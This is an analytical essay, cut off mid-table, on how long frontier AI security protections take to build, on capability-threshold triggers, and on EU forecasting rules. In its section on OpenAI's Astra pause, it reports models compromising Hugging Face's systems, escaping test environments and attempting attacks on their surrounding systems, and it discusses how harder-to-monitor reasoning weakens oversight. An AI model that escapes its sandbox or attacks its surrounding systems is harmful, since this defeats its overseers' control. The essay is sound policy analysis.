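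The scope has changed more than the date. RAND's 2024 report covered only the theft of model weights, but Thiergart and colleagues also want to protect research secrets and prevent sabotage. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* proposed five separate security levels for the know-how behind AI systems. Some of that know-how can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A company could therefore reach SL4 for its weights and still lose much of what a rival needs to build a similar model.

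### Controls that take months

Anthropic's ASL-3 security is a well-documented example of the faster work. In May 2025 the company announced that it had implemented more than 100 security controls. Under two-party authorisation, no employee can access the weights without a colleague's approval. Software allow-lists restrict work computers to approved programs.

Limits on outbound data slow the theft of model weights because the files are so large. If a model's weights take up two terabytes, a thief with a connection of 10 gigabits a second could copy them in about 27 minutes. If the company limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second, the same theft would take more than 18 days, giving the security team much longer to notice it.

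Anthropic published a list of planned controls in October 2024, seven months before the announcement. The list included fake model weights to trap intruders and sweeps of the premises for listening devices. Many of the controls were already working when the list came out, so the full lead time was longer than seven months. But the company could add most of them to the computers and offices it already had.

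On 14 May 2025, Anthropic also narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 had to stop, excluding sophisticated insiders and any insider working under a state's control. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the weapons threat ASL-3 addressed involved many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft by one of a few employees. That argument is reasonable for that threat, but RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so a planner shouldn't assume that ASL-3 and SL3 are equivalent.

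### Work that takes years

The draft SL5 standard focuses on requirements that a company must plan years ahead. Thiergart and colleagues lead a non-profit task force that includes engineers from AI companies, government security specialists and data-centre operators. Security officials from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft but don't necessarily endorse all of it.

Data-centre design comes early because it is hard to change after construction. Under the draft, a company would train and study its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. The weights would stay in enclaves, each inside a single building. The buildings would follow parts of the US government's construction rules for handling secret intelligence, including shielding to keep eavesdroppers from reading stray electronic signals. The company would have to move large amounts of data between enclaves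 on encrypted disks, which Thiergart and colleagues admit may make it impossible to train one model across several sites. A company that plans to train that way needs to settle whether it is possible before choosing where to build.

Architects don't yet have a finished standard to follow. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that, outside classified settings, current standards rarely require enough control of stray signals. The US standards body NIST published a first draft of its own gap analysis, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, in July 2026. A company building a data center today has to guess the final requirements or pay for more protection than it may need.

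AI chips are also slow to change. The draft calls for chips that protect the weights even when an attacker controls the rest of the computer. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the computer's main processor for part of that protection, and chip makers generally don't design commercial products to withstand physical attack. New security features take years to develop, so AI companies must ask for them while the manufacturer is still designing the chip's architecture. A company that asks later has to wait for another generation of chips or work around the problem in software.

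Companies would also have to assess suppliers continuously, test components for tampering and pass the requirements down to subcontractors. They would vet employees at five levels, and only people cleared at the highest level could enter the most sensitive areas without an escort. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that a private company can vet people well enough without government help. Nevo suggests that better screening may require changes to employment law, in which case a company's schedule would depend on when the legislature acts.

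Nevo expects full-scale SL5 data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars and thinks they are unlikely to be built without government support. The proposal starts with small prototypes that can run models but not train them from scratch. In an emergency, these could also house a model that is found to be dangerous only after training. That would be a useful stopgap, but it wouldn't protect the next training run.

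RAND generally advises companies to complete one security level before spending heavily on the next. If a company must climb several levels within a few years, however, RAND advises it to identify the slow items at the higher levels and start them in parallel. Each slow item needs its own date from the start-date formula, because a single date for "reaching SL4" would not show how early some of them must begin.

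The SL5 task force wants companies to complete the slow work in advance, so that they can activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. This resembles the Pentagon's plan in the 1990s to stay within three years of deploying a missile defence. Both plans depend on getting enough warning. OpenAI had about six months' warning before possible Critical capability in cybersecurity. With that much warning, a company could have SL5 active in time only if it decided immediately and had no delays.

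### Comparing the lead times with the thresholds

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 security across the industry for the automation of research done by large, top-tier teams and for novel chemical and biological weapons. For automated research, it also recommends controls on the insiders with the most access, including the chief executive.

Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate such research as soon as early 2027. This is an early possibility rather than a median forecast, but planners use such dates when being late would be very harmful. If SL4 takes two years, a company that wanted it by January 2027 had to begin in January 2025. If it takes three years, the company had to begin in January 2024, before RAND had published its final definition of SL4. If it takes five, the company had to begin in January 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

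The required level is also in dispute. Thiergart and colleagues describe a company approaching fully automated AI research as a primary use case for SL5, one level above Anthropic's recommendation. Anthropic's recommendation could rise or fall, because it depends on the strongest plausible attackers outside any enforced safety agreement. If SL5 proves necessary, a company that designed its data centres for SL4 may have to rebuild them.

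### From commitments to goals

If a model reaches a threshold before the developer's security is ready, the developer can stop or carry on. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that commitment on 24 February. It kept Anthropic's existing ASL-3 protections as a company commitment but made security at about SL4 a recommendation for the industry. A new Frontier Safety Roadmap set out public goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments".

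Anthropic's main reason was a collective-action problem, in which each company's best choice depends on what the others do. It argued that if it paused alone to build SL4, less careful rivals would set the pace of AI development and Anthropic would lose some of its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Williams and Freund describe a further reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive protections or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Williams and Freund wrote the assessment for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, but the views are their own.

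Critics complained that Anthropic had let people rely on a promise that it didn't keep. The first version of the policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause whenever it could build larger models sooner than it could meet the safety requirements. Supporters had cited that passage to people who doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. But a footnote contained an escape clause, which originally covered only an extreme emergency. From the second version, it let Anthropic consider lowering its protections if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections.

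Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, partly accepted the criticism. He wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause unilaterally, and that the company was responsible for that impression. One commenter on the post quoted an earlier description of such commitments, under which a company would delay a model "if needed" until its protections were ready. The commenter thought it would be odd if other companies' behaviour had been an unstated condition.

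Williams and Freund initially disliked the change but came to view it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think admitting a constraint is better than keeping a commitment the company won't follow. They also value the Roadmap and the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that the 11 other companies with similar frameworks may weaken theirs without becoming more open.

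They also point out that Anthropic used to begin from strong protections and could lower them if competitors did less, but now begins from weaker ones and will adopt stronger ones if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. This is a serious problem for slow security work, because a company that waits for its competitors to move may already have missed its latest start date.

The collective-action argument is a better reason not to pause than to start security work late. A pause holds back a company's models while its rivals continue, but designing a secure data centre in advance need not delay a release. Nevo makes a similar point about preparing for SL5 without yet adopting it. Early work still requires money and staff. Nevo argues that companies spend too little on security because they bear only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises their systems, and because a company that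 invests heavily on its own puts itself at a competitive disadvantage. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or investment for its Roadmap goals. That would have kept the slow work going without requiring a unilateral pause.

After giving up the commitment, Anthropic clarified in April that it was still free to pause, and it did so in November.

### What happened to the Roadmap goals

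By 2 April 2026, Anthropic had met two of its first goals. It had started two "moonshot" security projects and reported internally on how long to keep user data. It then decided not to set another dated goal for data retention. The table shows the status of its other main goals as of 19 October, according to Anthropic.

| Goal | Target date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| First phase of the moonshot security projects | 15 May 2026, moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved" |
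| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Met |
| Checks that Claude's training follows its published constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired |
| Automated search for jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Met early |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Central records and AI monitoring of development work | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Security improvements across the company | 1 July 2027 | Open, with new areas added |

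The automated jailbreak search matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons. It took one or two days, compared with weeks or months for the outside participants, so it could shorten one of the slowest stages of building misuse safeguards. The retired goal had mixed results. Anthropic stopped routinely checking samples of its training data because the checks found nothing its existing reviews had missed, but it admitted testing its alignment arguments less extensively than intended.

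Anthropic's moonshot projects are the most relevant to SL4 and SL5. The company postponed the first phase in May to put more people on company-wide security improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much extreme security would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had not built matching physical security controls because it prioritized other work.

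In October Anthropic added data-centre physical security to its list of company-wide improvements because it was building more data centres of its own. It aims to complete a strong majority of the list by July 2027. If its models can automate research by early 2027, even finishing on schedule will be several months too late.

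## Acting before a crossing is proved

A developer that has set a start date for work on a protection must still decide when to treat a particular model as dangerous, often while that model is still in training. If the developer waits for proof, it will decide after the crossing date. Several developers have therefore adopted rules that require them to act on weaker evidence, and OpenAI and Anthropic each used such a rule in the second half of 2026.

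### What triggers action

The simplest rule fixes when to test. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, required tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and also every three months. Under the compute rule, a company that scales up faster has to test sooner. The calendar rule was meant to catch improvements from later fine-tuning and better tools. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold figure but lengthened the calendar interval to six months.

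Google DeepMind adds an alert level below each of its Critical Capability Levels. A model that reaches the alert level might reach the Critical Capability Level before the next round of tests. In 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert level for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level. Google DeepMind responded by testing more often and speeding up work on protections.

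Matteo Pistillo and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behaviour, proposed in 2024 that developers also track "precursory capabilities", the smaller abilities a model needs before it can have a dangerous one. For example, to break into a hardened network unaided, a model has to find an unknown flaw, write an attack that exploits it, and usually combine several attacks. A developer can test for each ability separately and grow more worried as more of them appear. But such a list reflects how people would do the task. A model might find a way to skip a step, or gain the last two abilities in the same training run, and the developer would then have very little warning.

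A "cannot rule out" standard instead changes what a company has to show. Under an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic could release a model with ordinary protections only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise, including when it was uncertain, it had to apply the ASL-3 protections before release, which is why Claude Opus 4 has them.

OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, but gave no probability. The rule for choosing a ready date also determines how likely a capability must be before a company acts. A company that thinks being a month late is nine times as bad as being a month early should act once it sees a 10% chance that the model has the capability. The rule needs good tests, because poor ones never give a careful company enough evidence to rule out a capability, though a careless company can use them to rule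 out anything.

### How large the buffer has to be

Suppose that a test finds a model just short of the alert level. The next test is i months away, testers will then need e months to reach a conclusion, and the company will need r months to build whatever protection is missing. Capability may keep growing the whole time, so the buffer has to last at least

i + e + r

months. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the alert level has to sit below the threshold by a factor of g^((i + e + r)/12).

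Anthropic's 2023 figures leave slightly too little time if the protection still has to be built. At the ninefold yearly growth that the company later used as an illustration, a fourfold gain takes about seven and a half months, so the three-month rule would trigger the next test first. A model that narrowly misses the alert at one test could use up a factor of 1.7 of the sixfold buffer by the next, leaving a factor of about 3.5, which lasts 6.8 months. That is ample for the buffer's original purpose, since Anthropic had made it larger than the test interval so that training could continue while the tests ran. But the company's safeguards took at least seven months to build, and the tests take time too. Without the three-month rule, only a factor of 1.5 would remain at the next test, which lasts 2.2 months.

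The table gives the buffer for several combinations, again at ninefold yearly growth.

| Time between tests | Time to run the tests and respond | Buffer needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9 months | 6.2-fold |
| 3 months | 9 months | 9-fold |
| 7.6 months (fourfold growth) | 9 months | 21-fold |
| 3 months | 1 month | 2.1-fold |
| 7.6 months (fourfold growth) | 1 month | 4.8-fold |

Preparing the response in advance shrinks the buffer between the alert level and the dangerous level more than testing more often does. Going from quarterly to monthly tests cuts the buffer from 9-fold to 6.2-fold in effective compute, while having the protection nearly ready cuts it to 2.1-fold. A smaller buffer makes the alert more informative. A model with 1/21 of the effective compute of a dangerous one may show no sign of the ability, and nearly every model would trigger an alert set that low.

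All of this assumes that capability grows smoothly. It can also jump within one training run, so a company that tests only finished models may never see one inside the buffer.

### Tests have lead times too

Testing is quick while a model is far below a threshold, because failing an easy task is enough to show that it hasn't crossed. A model close to the threshold passes the easy tasks, so the company needs experts, realistic targets and time to argue about the results. OpenAI took a few days to conclude that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and another three and a half weeks to conclude that Astra had it.

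Outside review is slower. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report assessed the models the company had on 15 July, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November, nearly four months later. At the rate Kinniment and colleagues measured, time horizons on METR's software tasks double about once in that time. The review therefore covered models a good deal weaker than the ones Anthropic probably had by then.

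Tests can also become too easy. By February 2026 Anthropic's models had reached the top scores on most of its tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. In its summary of that review, METR (2026) criticised the survey's size and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any report that Opus 4.6 had automated a field of research.

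METR asked Anthropic for more leading indicators, meaning measurements that change before the outcome does. Six months later the shortage had got worse. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's second report, points out that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but was noticeably less confident because models had outgrown its best task-based tests.

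The UK AI Security Institute had a similar experience with its cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended range. On 1 December the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over the institute's hardest range without help in every run they completed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The range's designers had hardened it and left no deliberate way in, so both Astra models had to do original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the range at a median cost of $168.

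The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The models ran without safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Even so, a model beat the hardest range only eight months after one first beat the small range. If a replacement takes longer than that to design and build, the designers had to begin before any model had beaten even the small range. The institute thought its result supported OpenAI's Critical rating, but published it three months after GPT-6 Astra's release, so anyone who wanted independent confirmation before acting would have had to wait until December.

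### OpenAI's pause over Astra

OpenAI reached its "cannot rule out" conclusion on the night of 6 August and announced it the next day. The company was already slowing down because its models had compromised Hugging Face's systems during tests. It had stopped models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and then let projects resume one by one. The two-week training pause also followed the Hugging Face incident. So not all the time OpenAI lost that summer was due to the Astra rating.

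The rating led to further restrictions. OpenAI had already required its new monitoring for training and tests in which a model used tools. From 7 August it also required monitoring whenever anyone at the company used Astra with tools. If the monitors found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI also restricted Astra's network access, strengthened the protection of its weights and paused any work with the model that did not yet meet the new standard. On 18 August a significant amount of that work was still on hold, and the company was moving safety and alignment research to the new systems first.

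OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no total for the time lost. The largest training run restarted three weeks after the announcement, and on 1 September the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Astra came out 27 days after the announcement. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the planned release date as unclear, so nobody outside the company can calculate the delay. The rating delayed Astra by at most 27 days, and by that much only if OpenAI would otherwise have released it at once.

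OpenAI also limited the release at first, giving only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced security abilities, with wider access for defenders to follow. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview in April for similar reasons. OpenAI expected its safeguards to get in the way more than it wanted in the long run, and warned that they might interrupt long tasks unrelated to security.

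OpenAI's pause can be read as cautious or as late. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was proud that the company was "erring on the side of caution". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, contrasted that remark with the preceding three weeks, in which OpenAI's models had escaped from their test environments at least three times. Most of the security specialists in Muncaster (2026), *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*, welcomed the pause. John Strand, who owns a security company, welcomed it grudgingly, complaining that AI companies had been telling everyone else about the need for safeguards for more than a year without adopting them themselves. He wanted outside oversight.

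Both views are partly right, because they count from different dates. OpenAI acted more than three weeks before it was sure, and before release it finished the protections it thought necessary. But its framework also requires safeguards for a Critical model during development. Protection was late for part of that period, because staff were using Astra with tools before the company monitored all such use, and some of their work fell short of the standard OpenAI set once it took the danger seriously.

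The Hugging Face incident supports Strand's complaint in a different way. OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards it was then using for customers would have prevented the attack. The company already had these safeguards but lacked a rule about where to use them, and it had left them off during its own tests. Starting work earlier would not have helped.

OpenAI then tested whether Astra would repeat the behaviour by giving models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards off, tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but some of the monitoring that supports the result relies on reading a model's written reasoning. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's system card,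 Astra's reasoning had become substantially harder to monitor. OpenAI also uses detectors that inspect the model's internal activity, which don't depend on its written reasoning.

Nick Mo, another executive Muncaster quotes, doubted that holding Astra back achieved much, because attackers could already use open-weight models with similar abilities. He may be right about the poorly defended companies that most attackers go after, since attacking them doesn't require a Critical model. But he is probably wrong about the hardest targets, since even GPT-5.6 Sol could not beat the UK institute's hardest range.

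OpenAI had commercial reasons to want the release. According to Fortune (2026), it regards sales of AI for cyber defence as a crucial source of revenue, and customers for those products also learn from a Critical rating how capable the product is. The rating may still be sincere, but these incentives are a reason for someone outside the company to check both the rating and the decision that the safeguards were good enough.

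### Anthropic's declaration about automated research

Astra existed when OpenAI made its decision, but in November Anthropic declared a threshold met based on models it had not yet built.

The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic as a whole also reaches it if capabilities are improving at twice the baseline rate. The company compares its pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. AI must plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic's current policy requires only that the company "observe or expect" all this.

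Anthropic made the declaration in the paperwork for its stock market listing. It filed the first version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), on 26 October. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares that version with the two later amendments and with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2.

| Date | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | First filing | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
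| 2 November | First amendment | This had already happened to it once, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | It did not think that this model had met the threshold, but was uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two entries are consistent, because the system card describes one model and the amendment concerns the direction of the company's research. But a reader who saw only the system card would have misunderstood Anthropic's position. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

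The question had been close since the summer. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version, which METR read, was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

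From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, or almost two baseline years of work in one year. "Less than two" was accurate, but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low.

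The available measurements could not have settled the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on 11 weeks that researchers spent with the company's internal data and on interviews with its staff. Most of the researchers concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Scores on an index that combines many tests pointed to a factor of 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The baseline may also inflate these estimates, because Anthropic progressed fairly slowly for a stretch before late 2025, while its policy calls for a comparison with its fastest sustained progress.

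Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* also explains why researchers' own work must speed up by much more than two times to double overall progress. Progress comes partly from using more computing power, which AI assistance does not directly increase, so better methods would have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra puts the present requirement at about ten times, because new ideas get harder to find.

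In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but Cotra's estimate explains how staff could feel 12 times as fast when the company's progress had only doubled. It also means a company can't use its researchers' productivity directly as a trigger, because a doubling of their productivity would fall well short of this threshold.

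People who watched only released models saw less acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that one system card, from about six weeks before METR's assessment, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and another put it at about 1.7. The estimate reached 1.9 only when METR included unreleased models.

### What a trigger based on expectations gains and loses

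A company that acts on what it expects can avoid the delay of waiting for proof. Suppose a capability index normally rises ten points a year and each score may be off by two points. If progress doubles in speed, the index gains less than one extra point a month. A cautious observer who waits until the extra gain reaches four points, twice the possible error, will wait almost five months, and in that time the company will make nearly ten months' progress at the old rate. Anthropic has admitted that it once missed an acceleration until afterwards, which suggests that such delays happen in practice.

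Nobody can calculate how much time Anthropic gained, because it did not name the future models it had in mind or say how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Outsiders therefore can't check the declaration now, and they can't score it later because almost any outcome would be compatible with it.

METR saw more than the public could, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models, and explained that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR thought readers had to rely on its judgment much more than was ideal. Yet this was better than what outsiders usually get. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown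 calls* that most information about AI's risks comes from the companies themselves.

Anthropic could make such forecasts easier to check without revealing its methods. METR has already seen forecasts of how a future model will score. If Anthropic dated them and agreed in advance that METR could publish whether they came true, readers would learn how far to trust later forecasts. The results would come too late to check this declaration, but only a record of accurate forecasts would justify acting on a new one.

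Incentives also matter, because "expect" has no stated probability and the company decides when it applies. Arguably it applied in August, when Anthropic's private estimate was just below two and its models were still improving. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason to delay declaring that it applied. An early declaration is easier now that the strongest protections are only recommendations for the industry, but it also achieves less for the same reason.

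Anthropic's plans for this threshold include recording all critical development work and using AI to monitor the records for security threats from staff or AI systems. According to the filing, this is needed because people may lose the ability to understand and control parts of the work as Claude does more of it. The roadmap's target date for these measures is 1 January 2027, 52 days after Anthropic declared the threshold met.

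## Rules that ask developers when they expect higher risk tiers

No one had required Anthropic to date its expectations when it declared a threshold met on the basis of future models. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) does ask for dates, but only from developers that choose to sign it. The request is in the Safety and Security chapter, which is written for developers of the most capable models. A company can sign the Code to show that it complies with the AI Act, and the European Commission has confirmed that the Code is adequate for that purpose.

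### What Measure 1.1 requires

Each signatory writes a safety framework that divides the systemic risks from its models into tiers. Under Measure 1.1, the signatory has to provide, for each risk with tiers, "estimates of timelines when Signatories reasonably foresee" having a model that "exceeds the highest systemic risk tier already reached" by any of its existing models. The estimate can be a range or a probability distribution and can draw on joint forecasts with other companies. The signatory has to justify the estimate, including its assumptions and uncertainty.

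The clause is about having a model rather than releasing one, so the date a company gives should be close to its own crossing date. A company could give officials a forecast they can plan from, such as a 10% chance of reaching the next tier within 8 months and a 50% chance within 18 if its computing power keeps growing at the present rate. "Between one and five years", with a paragraph of reasons, would also fit the wording, but an official planning a nine-month project would then have to start it by a date anywhere from three months to more than four years away.

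Under the same measure, signatories describe the protections they would need at each tier. No measure in the Code covers how long those protections take to build. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, therefore receives a predicted date and a list of protections, but not the lead times needed to calculate when work on them should start.

Signatories must approve their framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the EU market, and the AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. Signatories publish a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information from it. EU confidentiality rules protect what the AI Office receives. The Code also recognises that information about a company's future plans may change.

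Signatories must keep the estimate up to date and make their best efforts to gather relevant evidence once a model is on the market. They reassess the whole framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it is becoming inadequate. A year is a long interval, because at the pace METR measured in November, time horizons on its software tasks would grow about tenfold. Signatories must also usually file a new report on each of their most capable models at least every six months. These reports describe how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months and how its successors may differ, but the Code doesn't call for dates.

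### What happens if the estimate is wrong

The Code's commitments attach no penalty to a wrong estimate, but a signatory that omits the estimate risks action by the European Commission, which focuses its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code. The Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures since 2 August 2026 (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The AI Act allows fines for misleading answers to such requests, so a company could be fined for giving the office a date it didn't believe.

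A forecast can still create an obligation before anyone knows whether it was right. If a signatory can reasonably foresee that a model's risks will soon be unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires it to act before proceeding.

All of this applies only while the company remains a signatory, and it can withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. It would still have to obey the AI Act, but the four duties that the chapter implements, as listed by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, do not mention forecasts. They are evaluating models, assessing and reducing risks, reporting serious incidents, and maintaining security.

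### How drafting narrowed the clause

The first draft of the Code, in November 2024, asked for "best effort" estimates of when a company would develop a model that triggered the company's own indicators of systemic risk. A month later, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) asked for an estimate for every tier the company had not yet reached, and a description of the milestones it expected along the way, such as changes in a measured indicator. It also proposed the share of unreached tiers with an estimate as a performance indicator, with a target of 100%.

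The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped all the performance indicators. The final text no longer includes milestones, and signatories estimate only when they expect to exceed the highest risk tier reached so far. They have to justify their estimates more fully than the second draft required, which is an improvement.

Dropping the later tiers matters most when preparations take a long time. Suppose that a company is in tier 1 and expects to reach tier 2 in six months and tier 3 a year after that. If tier 3 requires a secure data centre that takes three years to build, a company that starts building now will finish a year and a half after it expects to reach tier 3. Yet it can comply fully with Measure 1.1 by reporting only the six-month estimate for tier 2, and the AI Office would first learn of the tier 3 date after the company had reached tier 2.

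The milestones would also have let people check forecasts early. If a company says only that it expects to reach tier 2 in 18 months, no one can check that forecast until then. If it also says what change in test scores it expects after six months, and that change arrives in month two, tier 2 will probably come sooner than forecast, and everyone relying on the forecast has time to adjust.

### What signatories have made public

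OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its EU framework, sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. The parts on assessing risk and on the tiers give no date or range for reaching any of them, and no heading elsewhere in the document refers to timelines. OpenAI may well have given its estimates to the AI Office in the full version, as the Code allows. It publishes no tiers for harmful manipulation and calls its approach to that risk exploratory, so an outsider couldn't tell what level of capability an estimate would refer to.

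The highest cyber tier, Tier 3, has nearly the same definition as Critical capability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and the company concluded in September that Astra had reached Critical. That left nothing to forecast on the tiers published in May. The Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, so OpenAI would need a fourth. Any company that defines its tiers only a little ahead of its models could have this problem, and it happens when a forecast would be most useful.

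Companies have plenty of guidance on where to put an estimate. For example, METR's (2025) public-domain template framework, which draws mainly on the Code, has a heading for "Estimated timelines to higher tiers".

The timing information that companies publish tends to appear elsewhere, and it is vague. OpenAI's "near future" for High cyber capability turned out to mean less than three months. Anthropic gave a more specific date for automated AI research, early 2027 at the soonest, but no probability or later date, so a planner can't tell whether early 2027 is the company's 5th percentile or its 30th.

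### Company policies and American laws

Version 2 of Anthropic's policy, in force from October 2024 to February 2026, required informal forecasts as part of testing. Staff had to judge how likely it was that further training, or better methods of drawing out a model's abilities, would improve its results before the next round of tests. This question is narrower than the EU's, because it only covers whether a model that passes as safe today might fail in a few months. The answer can help to set a buffer, but it doesn't give a date for the next threshold. The Risk Reports under version 3 cover the company's plans but don't have to include dates for new capabilities. Anthropic's roadmap gives dates for finishing protections, but doesn't say when the company expects to need them.

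California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set capability thresholds and assess whether a model has reached them. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The provision closest to an early warning requires them to send the state a summary, by default every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. These summaries can alert the state to a danger before a model is released, but they concern models that already exist. The law doesn't require developers to say when they expect to cross the next threshold.

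New York's RAISE Act is similar but has a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. It doesn't require a forecast either. These reporting duties could still help others make better forecasts, because a record of incidents and assessments shows how quickly the dangers have been growing.

California does not require a date, and the EU lets companies omit commercially sensitive dates from the summary, so OpenAI's single public document can meet both sets of rules without a forecast.

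### The plan to pool forecasts

Each signatory estimates only when its own models will reach the next tier. A health ministry or a power company needs to know when *any* company's model will reach it, but sees none of the estimates. On 27 March 2026 the Signatory Taskforce, in which the AI Office and the signatories discuss how to apply the Code, considered a proposal to collect companies' forecasts twice a year and share them in anonymised, aggregated form. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make and score predictions, was involved, and signatories had questions about the proposal.

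The AI Office does not appear to have announced a decision since. The taskforce met again on 17 July. CADE's summary, *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), covers monitoring models after release, copyright, and clauses that let a company respond to less careful competitors, but doesn't mention forecasts.

The plan's usefulness would depend on how the forecasts are combined. In the table, five invented companies each forecast when their own models will cross the same threshold. The last column uses a lognormal curve with the same spread as in the running example.

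| Company | Median crossing date | Chance of crossing within 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 months away | 82% |
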